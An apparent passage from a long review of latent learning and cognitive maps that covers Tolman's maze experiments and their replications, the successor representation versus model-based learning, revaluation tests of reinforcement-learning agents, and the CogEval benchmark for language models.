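Seward's experiment is probably the best to copy. The experimenter would generate a new maze with invented names and let a model move around it. Each move would reveal what lies next, and no move would earn a reward. The experimenter would then tell the model which box contains food, without mentioning the route, and score its first choice at the junction.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a test of latent learning. People and models explored 43 small grid worlds without reward for as long as they liked, then had to predict hidden parts of the grid, notice a changed rule or reach a target arrangement. People did better than all five models tested, which included Claude 4 Sonnet and o3. The comparison somewhat favoured people, because the human score for each problem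 was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts and each model had one attempt. The models tested are also well behind current ones. The larger problem is that subjects knew before they explored what type of task would follow, so they could look for the information it required.

The timing of the score matters as much as the exploration. *Phasor Agents* (2026) tested simulated networks of oscillators, not language models. After 80 episodes without external reward, it introduced a goal and measured success before the agents had completed any rewarded trials. Agents with a simulated form of REM sleep succeeded 39.4% of the time, compared with 6.5% for agents without sleep. A language model's score should likewise come from its first attempts, at a checkpoint that the experimenter chose in advance.

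The experimenter would also have to decide where to store the record of exploration. If the transcript stays in the prompt, the test measures how well the model can use a record. To test what the model has stored in its weights, the experimenter would train it on the transcript, remove the transcript from the prompt, and run the four conditions that Lampinen and colleagues used. A control model should get the same amount of training on a different maze, so that general practice with mazes can't explain the result.

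Even then, a model could pass by remembering a single path it had taken to the box. *Phasor Agents* dealt with this by adding trials that the agent could complete only by a path it had never taken.

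## Shortcuts, detours and place learning in animals

The most famous shortcut test is the sunburst maze, which Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish described in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946).

### The sunburst maze

The experimenters trained 56 female rats on a set of raised wooden paths. Each rat crossed a round table 90 cm wide and entered a walled alley on the far side. At the end of the alley, the path turned left, then right, then right again into a straight 1.5-metre stretch to the food box. The only light in the room came from a 5-watt desk lamp 15 cm behind the food, which shone down this last stretch. After four days, each rat had made five complete runs.

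On the fifth day the experimenters removed the food box and every path beyond the alley, and blocked the alley's end. They then fixed 18 new paths around the table, 10 degrees apart. Twelve were 1.8 metres long, but the six on the left were only 60 cm long because the room was too small for longer ones. The lamp stayed where it was. A rat made its choice by running to the end of a long path. If it took a short one, it could choose again.

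Three rats made no choice within six minutes. The other 53 chose as follows:

| Path | Rats | Expected from random choice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Path 6, which led towards the food's old position | 19 | 4.4 |
| Path 1, the farthest to the right | 9 | 4.4 |
| Paths 5 and 7, on either side of path 6 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Paths 9 and 10, on either side of the blocked alley | 5 | 8.8 |
| The other six long paths | 15 | 26.5 |

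Tolman and colleagues concluded that some rats had learned where the food was, not just how to get there. They thought the other 64% would have learned this too with a few more days of training.

The rats took three and a half minutes on average to choose a path, and none took less than 85 seconds. All of them walked round the table and tried more than one path before running to the end of one. The result therefore shows where they ended up after exploring, which may differ from where they first expected the food to be.

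### Eighty years of replications

*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) covers 13 published studies of the maze, including the original, with 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. It sorts the experiments by the kind of path that subjects chose most often, provided they chose it more often than expected by chance.

| Preferred path | Share of experiments |
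|---|---:|
| Next to the blocked training path | 32% |
| None | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| A path with no special feature | 13% |
| One of the outermost paths | 6% |
| A path towards or away from a cue such as a lamp | 6% |

Even the 17% comes from a lenient count, which treated a tie between the shortcut and another path as a shortcut. Apart from the original experiment, the successes came from a group of four blind rats, an experiment that failed when its author repeated it, and experiments on people. The review is called a meta-analysis, but it counts experiments without pooling their results into one effect size, so the four blind rats count as much as a group of a hundred.

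None of the six studies published in the 20 years after Tolman's original found a preference for the shortcut. In the two that copied his apparatus and training closely, rats tended to choose the paths beside the blocked alley, which only 5 of Tolman's 53 rats had done. Across all the experiments, rats that chose these paths didn't favour the side where they would have met the old path beyond the block, which suggests they weren't trying to get back to it. They may have been repeating the first movement they had learned, leaving the table in a certain direction.

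In 1948 George Gentry and colleagues made these possibilities easier to distinguish by building a maze in which the training path left the table in the direction opposite the food. Grieves (2015), in *The Neural Basis of a Cognitive Map*, reports that 52.5% of the 80 rats chose the paths beside the old one, and only 5% chose the path to the food.

To explain why Tolman's rats did so much better, Duvelle and Grieves consider the rats' breed and sex, the amount of training, smells left on the paths and the scoring rules, but none of these explains the difference. They conclude that the sunburst maze alone is a poor demonstration of a cognitive map. They don't reject the idea of a cognitive map, and they think other evidence for it is better.

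A shortcut has to be new to count, but the sunburst maze's ring of new paths also makes a familiar maze strange. Rats in a strange place often explore or become anxious, and in one replication 53% of the rats never made a choice. Failure in this maze is therefore weak evidence that a rat didn't know where the food was.

### The lamp behind the food

For decades, the standard criticism of the original experiment was that the rats had run towards the lamp. This behaviour, called beacon following, requires no memory of how places connect. Tolman and colleagues had anticipated this objection. In training, the rats faced the lamp head-on during the final stretch, but on path 6 its light reached them at an angle of 50 degrees. The angles on paths 5 and 7 were 40 and 60 degrees, so rats following the light should have chosen those paths almost as often as path 6.

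Later experiments mostly rule out the lamp as an explanation for rats' choice of path. When experimenters moved the lamp, rats didn't follow it. Duvelle and Grieves found a preference for paths towards a lamp only in experiments on people.

Wilson and Wilson (2018) tested people in a virtual version of the maze. Those who saw a light above the goal in both training and testing were more likely to choose a corridor in the goal's direction, while those without the light didn't take the shortcut. A third group, for whom the light was moved by 90 degrees before the test, showed no clear preference for either the old goal or the light. Duvelle and Grieves note that all three groups pointed to the goal about equally well afterwards, although they had differed in how often they took the shortcut. Evidently, people can have knowledge that a simpler test detects but the maze does not.

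### Detour mazes

Detour tests are older than the sunburst maze. *Spatial inference without a cognitive map* (Bouchekioua, Blaisdell and colleagues, 2021) traces them to a 1929 experiment by Hsiao. Three paths of different lengths led to the same food, and in each training session a block closed the entrance to one of them. The rats learned to take the shortest open path.

Tolman and Honzik used a similar maze in 1930. Path 1 was short and straight. Path 2 was longer and joined path 1 for the final stretch just before the food. Path 3 was the longest and reached the food separately. In training, a block near the start of path 1 sent the rats down path 2, and they came to prefer the paths in order of length, shortest first.

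For the test, Tolman and Honzik moved the block to the stretch that paths 1 and 2 shared. A rat ran down path 1, met the block and went back to the start. If it had only a ranked list of habits, it should have tried path 2 next and met the same block again. Most of the rats took path 3 instead.

A graph is enough to explain this result, since the rat only needs to know that path 2 leads into the stretch it has just found blocked. A simpler memory is also enough, one that links path 2 to the sight of the shared stretch, which the rat has just learned to avoid. In a maze without high walls, the rat might also see the block from a distance.

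As with the sunburst maze, rats in later experiments performed less well. They often had to run into a block several times before they settled on the best detour. By then trial and error could explain the choice, since each failed run weakens the habit that led to it. Duvelle and Grieves add that Tolman and Honzik's methods have drawn criticism similar to their own.

### Place learning and response learning

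A rat that turns right at a junction and finds food could have learned either to turn right (response learning) or to go to that place (place learning). Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish separated the two in another experiment in 1946. Their maze was shaped like a plus sign, with a start at each end of one bar and a food box at each end of the other. Rats in one group always found food by making the same turn, so the correct box depended on where they started. Rats in the other group always found food in the same box, so they had to turn right from one start and left from the other.

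The rats that had to go to one place learned faster. Tolman took this as evidence that place learning was more natural than response learning, but experiments elsewhere often favoured response learning, and the debate lasted about a decade.

Duvelle and Grieves describe how Ritchie, working in Tolman's laboratory, found in 1947 that rats in a plus-shaped maze were steering by their home cages, which stood in a fixed part of the room. When Ritchie removed the cages, the rats' performance changed dramatically. In 1957 Frank Restle proposed that the available cues determine whether place learning or response learning dominates, and that neither is stronger in general. Many distinctive objects in a room favour place learning because they help the rat tell places apart, while a bare room favours response learning because the rat can rely only on its turns.

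Restle's proposal makes the sunburst result seem even more surprising, because Tolman's rats ran in a dark room with one lamp, which should have encouraged them to learn turns. The proposal also limits what we can conclude from the failed replications, because many took place in similarly bare surroundings.

Training, as well as cues, affects which strategy an animal uses. Wijnen, Genzel and van der Meij (2024), in *Rodent maze studies*, explain that long practice, or practice from only a few starting points, can shift an animal from going to a learned place to repeating a learned response. An experimenter can check which strategy a rat is using by starting it from the opposite arm of a plus-shaped maze. A rat that has learned a place goes to the same box as before, while a rat that has learned a response makes the same turn and ends up at the other box.

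Mark Packard and James McGaugh used this check in 1996. After eight days of training most of their rats went to the place, and after sixteen days most made the turn. But when the experimenters temporarily switched off the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits, the highly trained rats went to the place again. They had kept their knowledge of the place while acting from habit. Five runs in Tolman's maze are unlikely to have created such a habit, but some replications gave rats 20, 50 or 100 runs before the test.

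### Three other ways to take a shortcut

Suppose that a rat does take the shortcut. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, argued that this would still not show that it had a map. An experimenter must also establish that:

- the animal has never travelled the shortcut before;
- it is not using path integration;
- it is not recognising a familiar landmark from a new angle and moving towards it.

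The last condition covers a lamp or any other beacon at the goal.

Path integration is a running estimate of position based on the animal's own movement. *Path Integration in Mammals and Its Interaction with Visual Landmarks* (Etienne, Maurer and Séguinot, 1996) reports that mammals combine signals about acceleration, feedback from the body and stored commands to the muscles. This lets them return home, or to a known feeding place, even when nothing around them is familiar.

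A rat could have picked the best path in the sunburst maze by keeping track of its own movements, without remembering anything about the room. According to the published lengths, the route from the middle of the table to the food ran about 91 cm forward, 46 cm left, 46 cm forward and 152 cm right. The food was therefore 137 cm forward and 106 cm to the right, which is about 38 degrees to the right of the alley, and path 6 pointed 40 degrees to the right.

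But small errors add up during path integration, so some of these rats should have chosen path 5 or 7. Few did, which Duvelle and Grieves consider a problem for this explanation. However, a rat's map would presumably contain errors too, and the sharp peak at path 6 is hard to explain on any account.

Bennett applied the three conditions to well-known claims about other animals. In 1986 James Gould reported that honeybees flew directly between two feeding sites that they had visited only separately. Other researchers either failed to repeat this or succeeded only when the bees could see prominent landmarks near the other site. Emil Menzel carried chimpanzees around a familiar enclosure while hiding food, and they later collected it by shorter routes than the one he had taken. Since the chimpanzees knew the enclosure, they could have headed for landmarks near each hiding place.

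Grieves describes an experiment on Alsatian dogs that shows how hard the conditions are to meet. In 1987 Nicole Chapuis and Christian Varlet led each dog from a starting point in a meadow to a hidden piece of meat, back to the start, and then to a second piece. The pieces lay 24 and 40 metres from the start, in directions 30 degrees apart. When released, the dogs went to the nearer piece and then straight to the other, a walk of about 23 metres instead of 64 metres by way of the start. The experimenters had not led them along that line, but a dog could have calculated it from its two earlier walks or headed for a bush it remembered near the meat.

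Bennett found no experiment on any species, including humans, that ruled out both path integration and familiar landmarks as explanations, and recommended that researchers stop using the term "cognitive map".

### Rats that know the shortcut already

The requirement that a shortcut be new matters a great deal. In *Cognitive maps and spatial inference in animals* (2013), Grieves and Dudchenko report three experiments with rats. In the first, eight rats learned to walk through four connected boxes to reach food. The experimenters then blocked the usual route and opened three new ones, and the rats didn't prefer the one that led directly to the food. They also failed on open platforms from which they could see the other platforms.

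Grieves describes the third experiment in more detail. It used new rats, which started on a central platform and reached the food by way of a second platform. A direct alley also joined the start to the food, and a matching alley on the other side of the maze led to a platform without food.

Before training, every rat spent a total of 55 minutes exploring the maze with no food in it. Half the rats could use the two direct alleys, which transparent barriers blocked for the other half. The barriers then blocked both alleys for all the rats during 110 training runs. In the test, the experimenters closed the trained route and opened the direct alleys, along with a familiar alley that had never led to food.

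Four of the five rats that had explored the shortcut and completed training took it first. The other six rats all chose the matching alley instead, which led away from the food.

The rats' success does not meet Bennett's test, because they had travelled the shortcut before. But they had found no food at the end of it then, and during training they could reach the food only by another route. To choose correctly, they had to combine what they had learned about the shortcut with what they later learned about the food. This is latent learning again, and a graph is enough to explain it.

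The unsuccessful rats are harder to explain, because path integration should have led them to the shortcut, and so should walking towards a platform they could see. If they had been guessing between the two new alleys, all six would have chosen the wrong one only about once in 64 times, so something seems to have drawn them to it. They may have given up on the side of the maze where they found their usual way to the food closed. Grieves and Dudchenko conclude that rats cannot make new spatial inferences, which is a strong claim to base on such small groups. Distinctive surroundings may also help. Grieves cites a 2006 experiment in which rats failed to take a shortcut in a maze with plain walls, but another group succeeded after training with distinctive walls.

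### The case for the map

Defenders of cognitive maps have challenged Bennett's conditions as well as his conclusion. Gallistel and Cramer (1996), in *Computations on Metric Maps in Mammals*, propose that animals build a map by combining path integration with the perceived distance and direction of things around them. The animal uses path integration to track its own position, which it needs in order to place each landmark on the map. If this is right, an experiment that excludes path integration may exclude part of the mapping system itself. The objection seems sound, but the older experiments still don't show that animals have maps, because path integration can guide a single shortcut without one.

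In *Taking Shortcuts in the Study of Cognitive Maps*, Miller (2021) questions the long search for one behaviour that proves an animal has a map. Animals may have several representations that together guide their movements, and Miller thinks it is more useful to find out what these contain and what happens when they conflict.

Some of the best behavioural evidence now comes from bats. In 2020 Lee Harten and colleagues reported tracking young fruit bats from their first flights outdoors. Because they had a record of where each bat had been, they could identify shortcuts that were new to it, which had been difficult in most studies of wild animals. Familiar landmarks are harder to rule out as an explanation, because a flying bat can see a long way.

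Defenders also cite evidence from the brain. Rats with hippocampal damage are worse at using distant cues to find a place. Despite the failed shortcuts, Grieves concludes that animals do have a cognitive map and that place cells are a suitable basis for it. In a maze with four parallel compartments, many place cells fired at similar positions in several compartments, but this happened less often when the compartments fanned out. Rats also found it harder to learn which smell signalled food in each compartment when the compartments were parallel, as one would expect if rats used place cells to tell compartments apart.

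Other recordings fit the cognitive map hypothesis less well. Grieves trained rats on a maze where two routes led to the same goal, and recorded place cells in the start box. Of the cells whose activity depended on where the rat was about to go, 27 distinguished the two routes and only one responded to the shared goal.

No one seems to have recorded place cells in the sunburst maze, but in 2004 Gary Muir and Jeffrey Taube recorded head-direction cells there, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular direction. Duvelle and Grieves report that the cells' preferred directions shifted by less than one degree on average between training and test, yet the rats chose the shortcut first in only one of 16 sessions, so a stable sense of direction wasn't enough to make them use it.

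Place cells may also leave out information that a detour requires. In *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021) recorded from rats in four identical boxes arranged in a square. The cells' activity reflected where the rat was in the whole square, but not which boxes were connected. This is closer to a layout without a graph of connections. The rats that took only a familiar shortcut behaved as if they had the graph but not the layout.

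## Reward and transition revaluation: three kinds of learner

The rats that took a familiar shortcut to food combined facts they had learned at different times. They may have stored the links of the maze and searched through them, or they may have stored only a cruder record of where each corridor usually leads in the end. With either memory, they could choose the right route after the food moved, but only the stored links would let them do so after a corridor started to lead somewhere else.

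Two tests use this difference. Reward revaluation changes a goal's value after the subject has learned the route to it. Transition revaluation changes which place leads to which. In both tests, the subject must then choose again without retraining.

### Six rooms and a lobby

In this example, a lobby has two doors. One opens into room 1, which leads to room 3 and then to room 5, where the subject finds 10 dollars. The other opens into room 2, which leads to room 4 and then to room 6, where the subject finds 50 dollars. The subject can't return to an earlier room, and every visit ends in room 5 or 6. After enough visits, the subject always chooses room 2.

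For reward revaluation, the experimenter drops the subject in room 3. It walks on to room 5 and finds 100 dollars there.

In transition revaluation, the money stays at 10 and 50 dollars, but the doors change. The subject starts in room 3 and finds that it now leads to room 6, then starts in room 4 and finds that it leads to room 5.

Back in the lobby, the subject should choose room 1 after either change. It would get 100 dollars instead of 50 after the reward change, and 50 instead of 10 after the transition change. But it has never walked from the lobby to the new outcome, so it has to combine what it just saw with what it learned before.

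In the calculations below, the discount factor γ is 1, so a dollar three rooms away counts as much as a dollar in the next room.

### The model-free learner

A model-free learner stores how good each action has been and nothing about where it leads. Carvalho and colleagues give the best-known update rule, Q-learning:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking action a in place s, and s′ is the place where the agent ends up. The "max" is the highest stored value among the actions available there. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves its old estimate towards the new one.

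Suppose α is 1 and all values start at 0. Value spreads back only one place per walk, as it would in Tolman and Honzik's maze, so the value of the lobby door to room 1 reaches 10 on the third walk through it. The value of the door to room 2 reaches 50 in the same way.

In the reward test, the agent walks from room 3 to room 5 and raises its value for leaving room 3 to 100. It doesn't visit the lobby or room 1, so the lobby doors keep their values of 10 and 50. The agent therefore chooses room 2 and misses the 100 dollars. In the transition test, the value of leaving room 3 rises to 50 and the value of leaving room 4 falls to 10, but the lobby doors stay at 10 and 50. The agent chooses room 2 and gets 10 dollars.

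Some model-free learners also keep an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent places and actions that lets one reward update the values along a whole route. This is why the experimenter has to place the subject directly in room 3. A subject that had walked there from the lobby would have the lobby door in its trace and could update that door's value without knowing how the rooms connect.

### The successor representation

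The successor representation is a stored table of how often each place will be visited in future from each other place. Let T be a table of single steps, in which the entry for two rooms is the probability that the agent goes straight from one to the other under its usual policy. The successor table M adds up the rooms it will reach after any number of steps:

M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

I counts the room where the agent is now, γT counts the next room, and γ²T² counts the room after that. If R lists the reward in each room, the values are

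V = MR

*Reward Bases* derives this by writing out the usual sum of future rewards and factoring out R. Carvalho and colleagues count rewards from the next place onward. The version above also counts the reward in the current room, so a room's value is all the reward the subject will collect from the moment it enters.

For the six rooms, M is:

| From | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
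| Room 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Room 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Room 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Room 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Room 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Room 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only rooms 5 and 6 contain money, so V(1) = 1 × 10 + 0 × 50 = 10 and V(2) = 0 × 10 + 1 × 50 = 50.

After finding 100 dollars in room 5, the agent changes one entry in R and does not change M. V(1) becomes 1 × 100 + 0 × 50 = 100, while V(2) is still 50, so the agent chooses room 1 and passes the reward test.

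The transition test gives a different result because the agent doesn't store T and can't recalculate M from it. It learns M from experience, one row at a time:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here M(s, ·) is the row for room s, and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 for room s and 0 everywhere else. The rule has the same form as the model-free update, with visits in place of rewards, so it has the same weakness. The agent corrects only row 3 when it walks from room 3 to room 6, and only row 4 when it walks from room 4 to room 5. Row 1 still predicts room 5 and row 2 still predicts room 6, which gives V(1) = 10 and V(2) = 50. The agent therefore chooses room 2 and gets 10 dollars.

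Its table is now inconsistent. Room 3 has a value of 50 and room 1 has a value of 10, although room 1 leads only to room 3.

### The model-based learner

A model-based learner stores where each action leads and works out the best route when it must choose. It can do this with the formula

V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σ T(s′|s, a)V(s′)

where the sum covers every place s′ that action a might lead to. After the reward change, the agent looks ahead from room 1 through room 3 to room 5 and gets 0 + 0 + 100 = 100, compared with 50 for room 2. After the transition change, the stored steps run from room 1 through room 3 to room 6, so V(1) = 0 + 0 + 50 = 50. For room 2 they run through room 4 to room 5, so V(2) = 10. It chooses correctly both times.

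| Learner | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the reward change | Values of rooms 1 and 2 after the transition change |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 10 and 50 (fails) | 10 and 50 (fails) |
| Successor representation | 100 and 50 (passes) | 10 and 50 (fails) |
| Model-based | 100 and 50 (passes) | 50 and 10 (passes) |

This flexibility takes computation. Carvalho and colleagues note that updating every place once takes a number of steps proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of places. A building with 100 rooms and four actions in each would need about 40,000 steps per round of updates. An agent can save work by looking ahead only from where it stands, but the number of possible routes still grows quickly with their length.

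The successor learner passed the reward test partly because the building offers no choices after the lobby. Suppose room 3 had a second door, to an empty room 7, and the agent had learned never to use it. The experimenter then puts 100 dollars in room 7 and places the agent there. Only a reward has changed, but M still predicts no visits to room 7 from room 1, because a successor table describes where the agent went under its old policy, which never led there. V(1) stays at 10, and the agent chooses room 2. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) uses such tables to model latent learning, where how an animal moves while exploring affects what it has learned when food appears.

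### Outcome devaluation

Psychologists changed the value of rewards in experiments long before they compared these three learners. In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after a meal. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn from pressing that the food has become worse. If it presses less from the start, it must have linked the lever to the food and the food to its new value. Tolman and Gleitman's rats made a similar inference when they avoided the arm leading to a box where they had been shocked.

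A model-free learner would keep pressing, and rats sometimes do. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes how this behaviour depends on the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Rats with damage to its dorsomedial part can't adjust to devaluation, while rats with damage to its dorsolateral part still adjust even after training that would normally produce a habit. Many researchers concluded that the brain contains a model-based system and a model-free system that compete to control behaviour.

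Devaluation alone can't support the model-based half of this conclusion. The lever still leads to the same food, so a successor learner would also press less after updating the food's value. Russek and colleagues group latent learning with devaluation because it too changes only a reward. Contingency degradation is a version of the lever experiment that changes a transition. The experimenter gives the rat food whether or not it presses, so pressing no longer makes food more likely, though the food has not lost value.

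### People in both tests

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and several colleagues published a direct comparison of the two kinds of revaluation in people. Momennejad later helped turn the six rooms into a prompt for language models. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the task. Participants saw two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward. They then saw shorter sequences that began with the second stimulus, which corresponds to being dropped in room 3 or 4. In one condition, the two rewards were swapped. In the other, the third stimuli were swapped and each kept its original reward. Finally, participants said which of the two starting stimuli they preferred.

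In both reward and transition revaluation, the middle stimulus that used to come before the larger reward now comes before the smaller one. A model-free learner would therefore learn the same thing in both conditions and keep its original preference between the starting stimuli.

People changed their preferences in the right direction in both conditions, but more so after reward revaluation. A simple mixture of model-free and model-based learning doesn't predict this difference, because the model-based part should help equally in both conditions. A successor representation explains why people adjust better to new rewards, but on its own it predicts no adjustment to new transitions. People seem to use something like a successor representation, along with a way of partly correcting it.

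This inference depends on people having noticed and remembered the two changes equally well. If a swapped reward is easier to remember than a swapped sequence, a purely model-based learner with an imperfect memory could produce the same pattern.

*Trial by trial learning of successor representations* provides further evidence without relying on revaluation. It uses people's reaction times as they respond to sequences drawn from a graph. The times depend on what people expect next, so they show how these expectations change with each trial. A hybrid model that included a successor representation explained the reaction times best.

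### Repairing the table by replay

Russek and colleagues propose two ways to repair an outdated successor table. An agent could also store single-step transitions and use them to recalculate M when it has to choose, which makes it partly model-based. Or it could keep correcting M between choices by replaying old experiences. This resembles Dyna, Richard Sutton's earlier method for model-free learning, in which an agent learns from remembered or imagined steps as if it were actually taking them.

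Consider the transition test once more. The agent has corrected rows 3 and 4 of M, but rows 1 and 2 are out of date. Suppose it now recalls walking from room 1 to room 3, and its learning rate α is 0.5. The update moves row 1 halfway towards what row 3 now predicts, so M(1, 5) falls from 1 to 0.5 and M(1, 6) rises from 0 to 0.5:

V(1) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30

If the agent also recalls walking from room 2 to room 4, V(2) falls to 30 and the agent no longer prefers either room. After a second replay of each memory, V(1) is 40 and V(2) is 20, so the agent's preference has reversed without another walk from the lobby.

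This could explain why people partly succeed. Someone who replays the right memories a few times will shift towards room 1, and someone who doesn't will stay with room 2. The reward test needs no replay, so people should do better on it. But some amount of replay could account for almost any degree of success, so the explanation needs evidence that people who replay more also adjust better.

In four experiments reported in 2014, Gershman, Markman and Otto combined revaluation with a second task that occupied people's attention. The results best fitted an account in which two systems cooperate, and one trains the other by replaying or simulating experience.

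### Rats and people in changing mazes

A real maze requires many decisions, not just the one that the six rooms allow. De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, tested nine rats and 18 people in a square maze made of 100 removable tiles. The rats ran on a real maze, two metres wide, for chocolate milk, and the people walked through a virtual copy for money. Fog on the virtual floor hid all but the nearest tiles. The goal was invisible but always in the same place relative to a black wall.

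After training on the full square, both species faced the same 25 layouts in the same order. The experimenters removed tiles to block the direct route to the goal, so the subjects had to find detours or use new shortcuts. Each layout lasted ten trials of up to 45 seconds, from different starting points.

People reached the goal more often than rats and by shorter routes, but the two species tended to use the same parts of the maze. Both improved over the ten trials and sometimes took a nearly optimal route on their first attempt at a new layout.

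To find out which learner the rats and people resembled, de Cothi and colleagues moved simulated agents along the routes the subjects had taken. At each step, they calculated how likely the agent was to make the same move. The successor agent matched best on 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and the model-free agent matched worst overall.

The agents then chose their own routes. The model-free agent often stayed near a barrier that blocked its old route. The successor agent made similar mistakes at first but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials. The model-based agent did best, and in the first five trials it reached the goal more often than the rats or people. Its overall success rate was also the closest to people's, but the successor agent's choices and routes were generally more like those of both rats and people.

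In one exception, people's routes were closer to those of the model-based agent in the first five trials of a new layout and closer to those of the successor agent in the last five. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that people plan while a layout is new and later save effort by relying on what they have stored. But the later starting points also required longer and more winding routes, so the change may reflect the difficulty of the routes rather than how well people knew the layout.

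The comparison also depends on how the agents were designed. The model-based agent remembered every tile it had come across and always found the shortest route on its internal map. A model-based learner that looked only a few steps ahead, or forgot some of the barriers, might have matched the animals better. None of the agents used replay. De Cothi and colleagues also ranked the layouts by how hard they were for the rats, and this ranking agreed with the successor agent's ranking no better than with the model-based agent's.

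*The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (Fakhari, Khodadadi and Busemeyer, 2017), an earlier study, reached a different conclusion about people. Participants moved a marker across a grid of 28 cells with hidden obstacles and penalties. They had 120 practice trials. In the first experiment, the shortest path then had the lowest expected payoff, because one of its cells usually carried a 75-point penalty. On about a third of the later trials, a barrier blocked the best path. The best detour in the first experiment was also longer than the alternative, so people couldn't find it just by minimising distance.

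Fakhari and colleagues compared 12 models. They fitted each one to trials on which the best path was open, then used the same settings to predict what people would do when it was blocked. Model-based learning gave the best account. The test was demanding because the models weren't fitted to the detours they had to predict. But participants had been told in the instructions that an accident might block a route, and in two of the three experiments the start and goal stayed the same throughout the test. After the first few blocked trials, people could have remembered the detour instead of planning it.

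The two studies may not conflict, because a small grid with a warning about roadblocks encourages planning, while a large maze in fog makes it harder. De Cothi and colleagues predict that people will look more model-based when layouts change quickly or when they can see more of the maze.

### Artificial agents that failed

Researchers know exactly what an artificial agent stores, so its test results should be easier to interpret. An agent whose designers have given it a model of its environment should pass. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapted reward revaluation to test whether such agents do.

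In one reward revaluation test, an agent first learns a task with two goals, worth 4 and 2 points, and comes to prefer the first from almost everywhere. The first goal's value then drops to 1 point, which the agent discovers while confined to a small area around that goal. It should then head for the second goal from almost everywhere else, including places it hasn't visited since the change.

The experimenters tested MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model and uses it to search ahead. MuZero had achieved the best results of its time on Atari video games, and this task was much simpler than most of them: driving an underpowered cart up a hill or stopping it at the bottom. The experimenters measured regret, which adds up how often the agent still fails as it trains on the whole changed task. An ideal model-based agent would score 0. MuZero scored 2,240 with its best settings, the equivalent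 of failing every time for 2,240 training steps. Sarsa, a model-free learner, scored 7,300. MuZero had therefore learned something useful from the change, but it didn't behave like an agent that had worked out the consequences.

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test and applied it to two other agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2. Both agents learned from images of the scene to move a jointed arm to a target, but neither adapted when the value of one target changed.

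To find out why, Wan and colleagues compared simple agents in a grid world. All of them learned a model, but only one adapted. One agent that failed updated only the value of its current location. In the six rooms, such an agent could discover the 100 dollars and store that fact correctly. Back in the lobby, it would look one room ahead, find the old value of 10 for room 1 and choose room 2. Wan and colleagues think this is part of MuZero's problem too. Another agent that failed predicted where it would be two steps later, and that prediction depended on its old habits, as a successor table does. After the change, these two agents earned even less than Sarsa, which kept collecting 1 point from the first goal while they mostly moved back and forth without reaching either goal.

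DreamerV2 had a different problem. It kept overestimating the first target because it learns from a store of past experiences, and most of these still showed the target with its old reward. When Wan and colleagues emptied the store when the reward changed, the agent learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. This is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data.

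All these tests changed only a reward. An agent that passes them might still fail when a transition changes.

Later work addressed DreamerV2's difficulty by forgetting more selectively. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) removes old experiences only if they are close to new ones. This discards outdated experiences from the area around the changed target but keeps the rest, and DreamerV2 adapted with this modification. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses different models for different parts of the environment, so that learning about one part doesn't overwrite another. The standard versions of PlaNet and Dreamer failed again, while the versions with partial models adapted much faster than those with local forgetting.

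## CogEval: the maze experiments rewritten as text prompts

About six years after comparing the two kinds of revaluation in people, Ida Momennejad described the lobby and its six rooms in words and gave the description to ChatGPT. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Momennejad recalls starting with experiments on people and Tolman's studies of rats, then recruiting colleagues to write more prompts. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (2023), Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4, on these prompts and concluded that the models had little or no ability to use cognitive maps.

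### Four rules for testing a model

CogEval is their name for the method, which they intended for any mental ability. At the time, many claims about the abilities of language models rested on a few impressive conversations. Momennejad and colleagues wanted researchers to follow four rules from experimental psychology instead:

1. Define the ability. Here it is having a cognitive map and using it to make plans that adapt to changes.
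2. Choose tasks with construct validity, meaning that there is good reason to think they measure this ability.
3. Use many tasks and collect many answers to each.
4. Vary the conditions, to separate the ability from other influences, such as the topic of the question.

CogEval adapts published experiments on people to satisfy its rule about validity. But psychologists established what those experiments measure in people looking at pictures, and the experiments may not measure the same thing in a model reading text.

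The change to text did help with another problem, contamination, in which a model does well on a test because it read the questions and answers during training. Since the original experiments used images or videos, the text prompts were new. As a check, Momennejad and colleagues gave GPT-4 a reference to a figure in one of the original papers and asked it to explain the experiment and draw the map, which it failed to do. The check is less useful for later models, because the prompts have been online since then.

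### Graphs, domains and conditions

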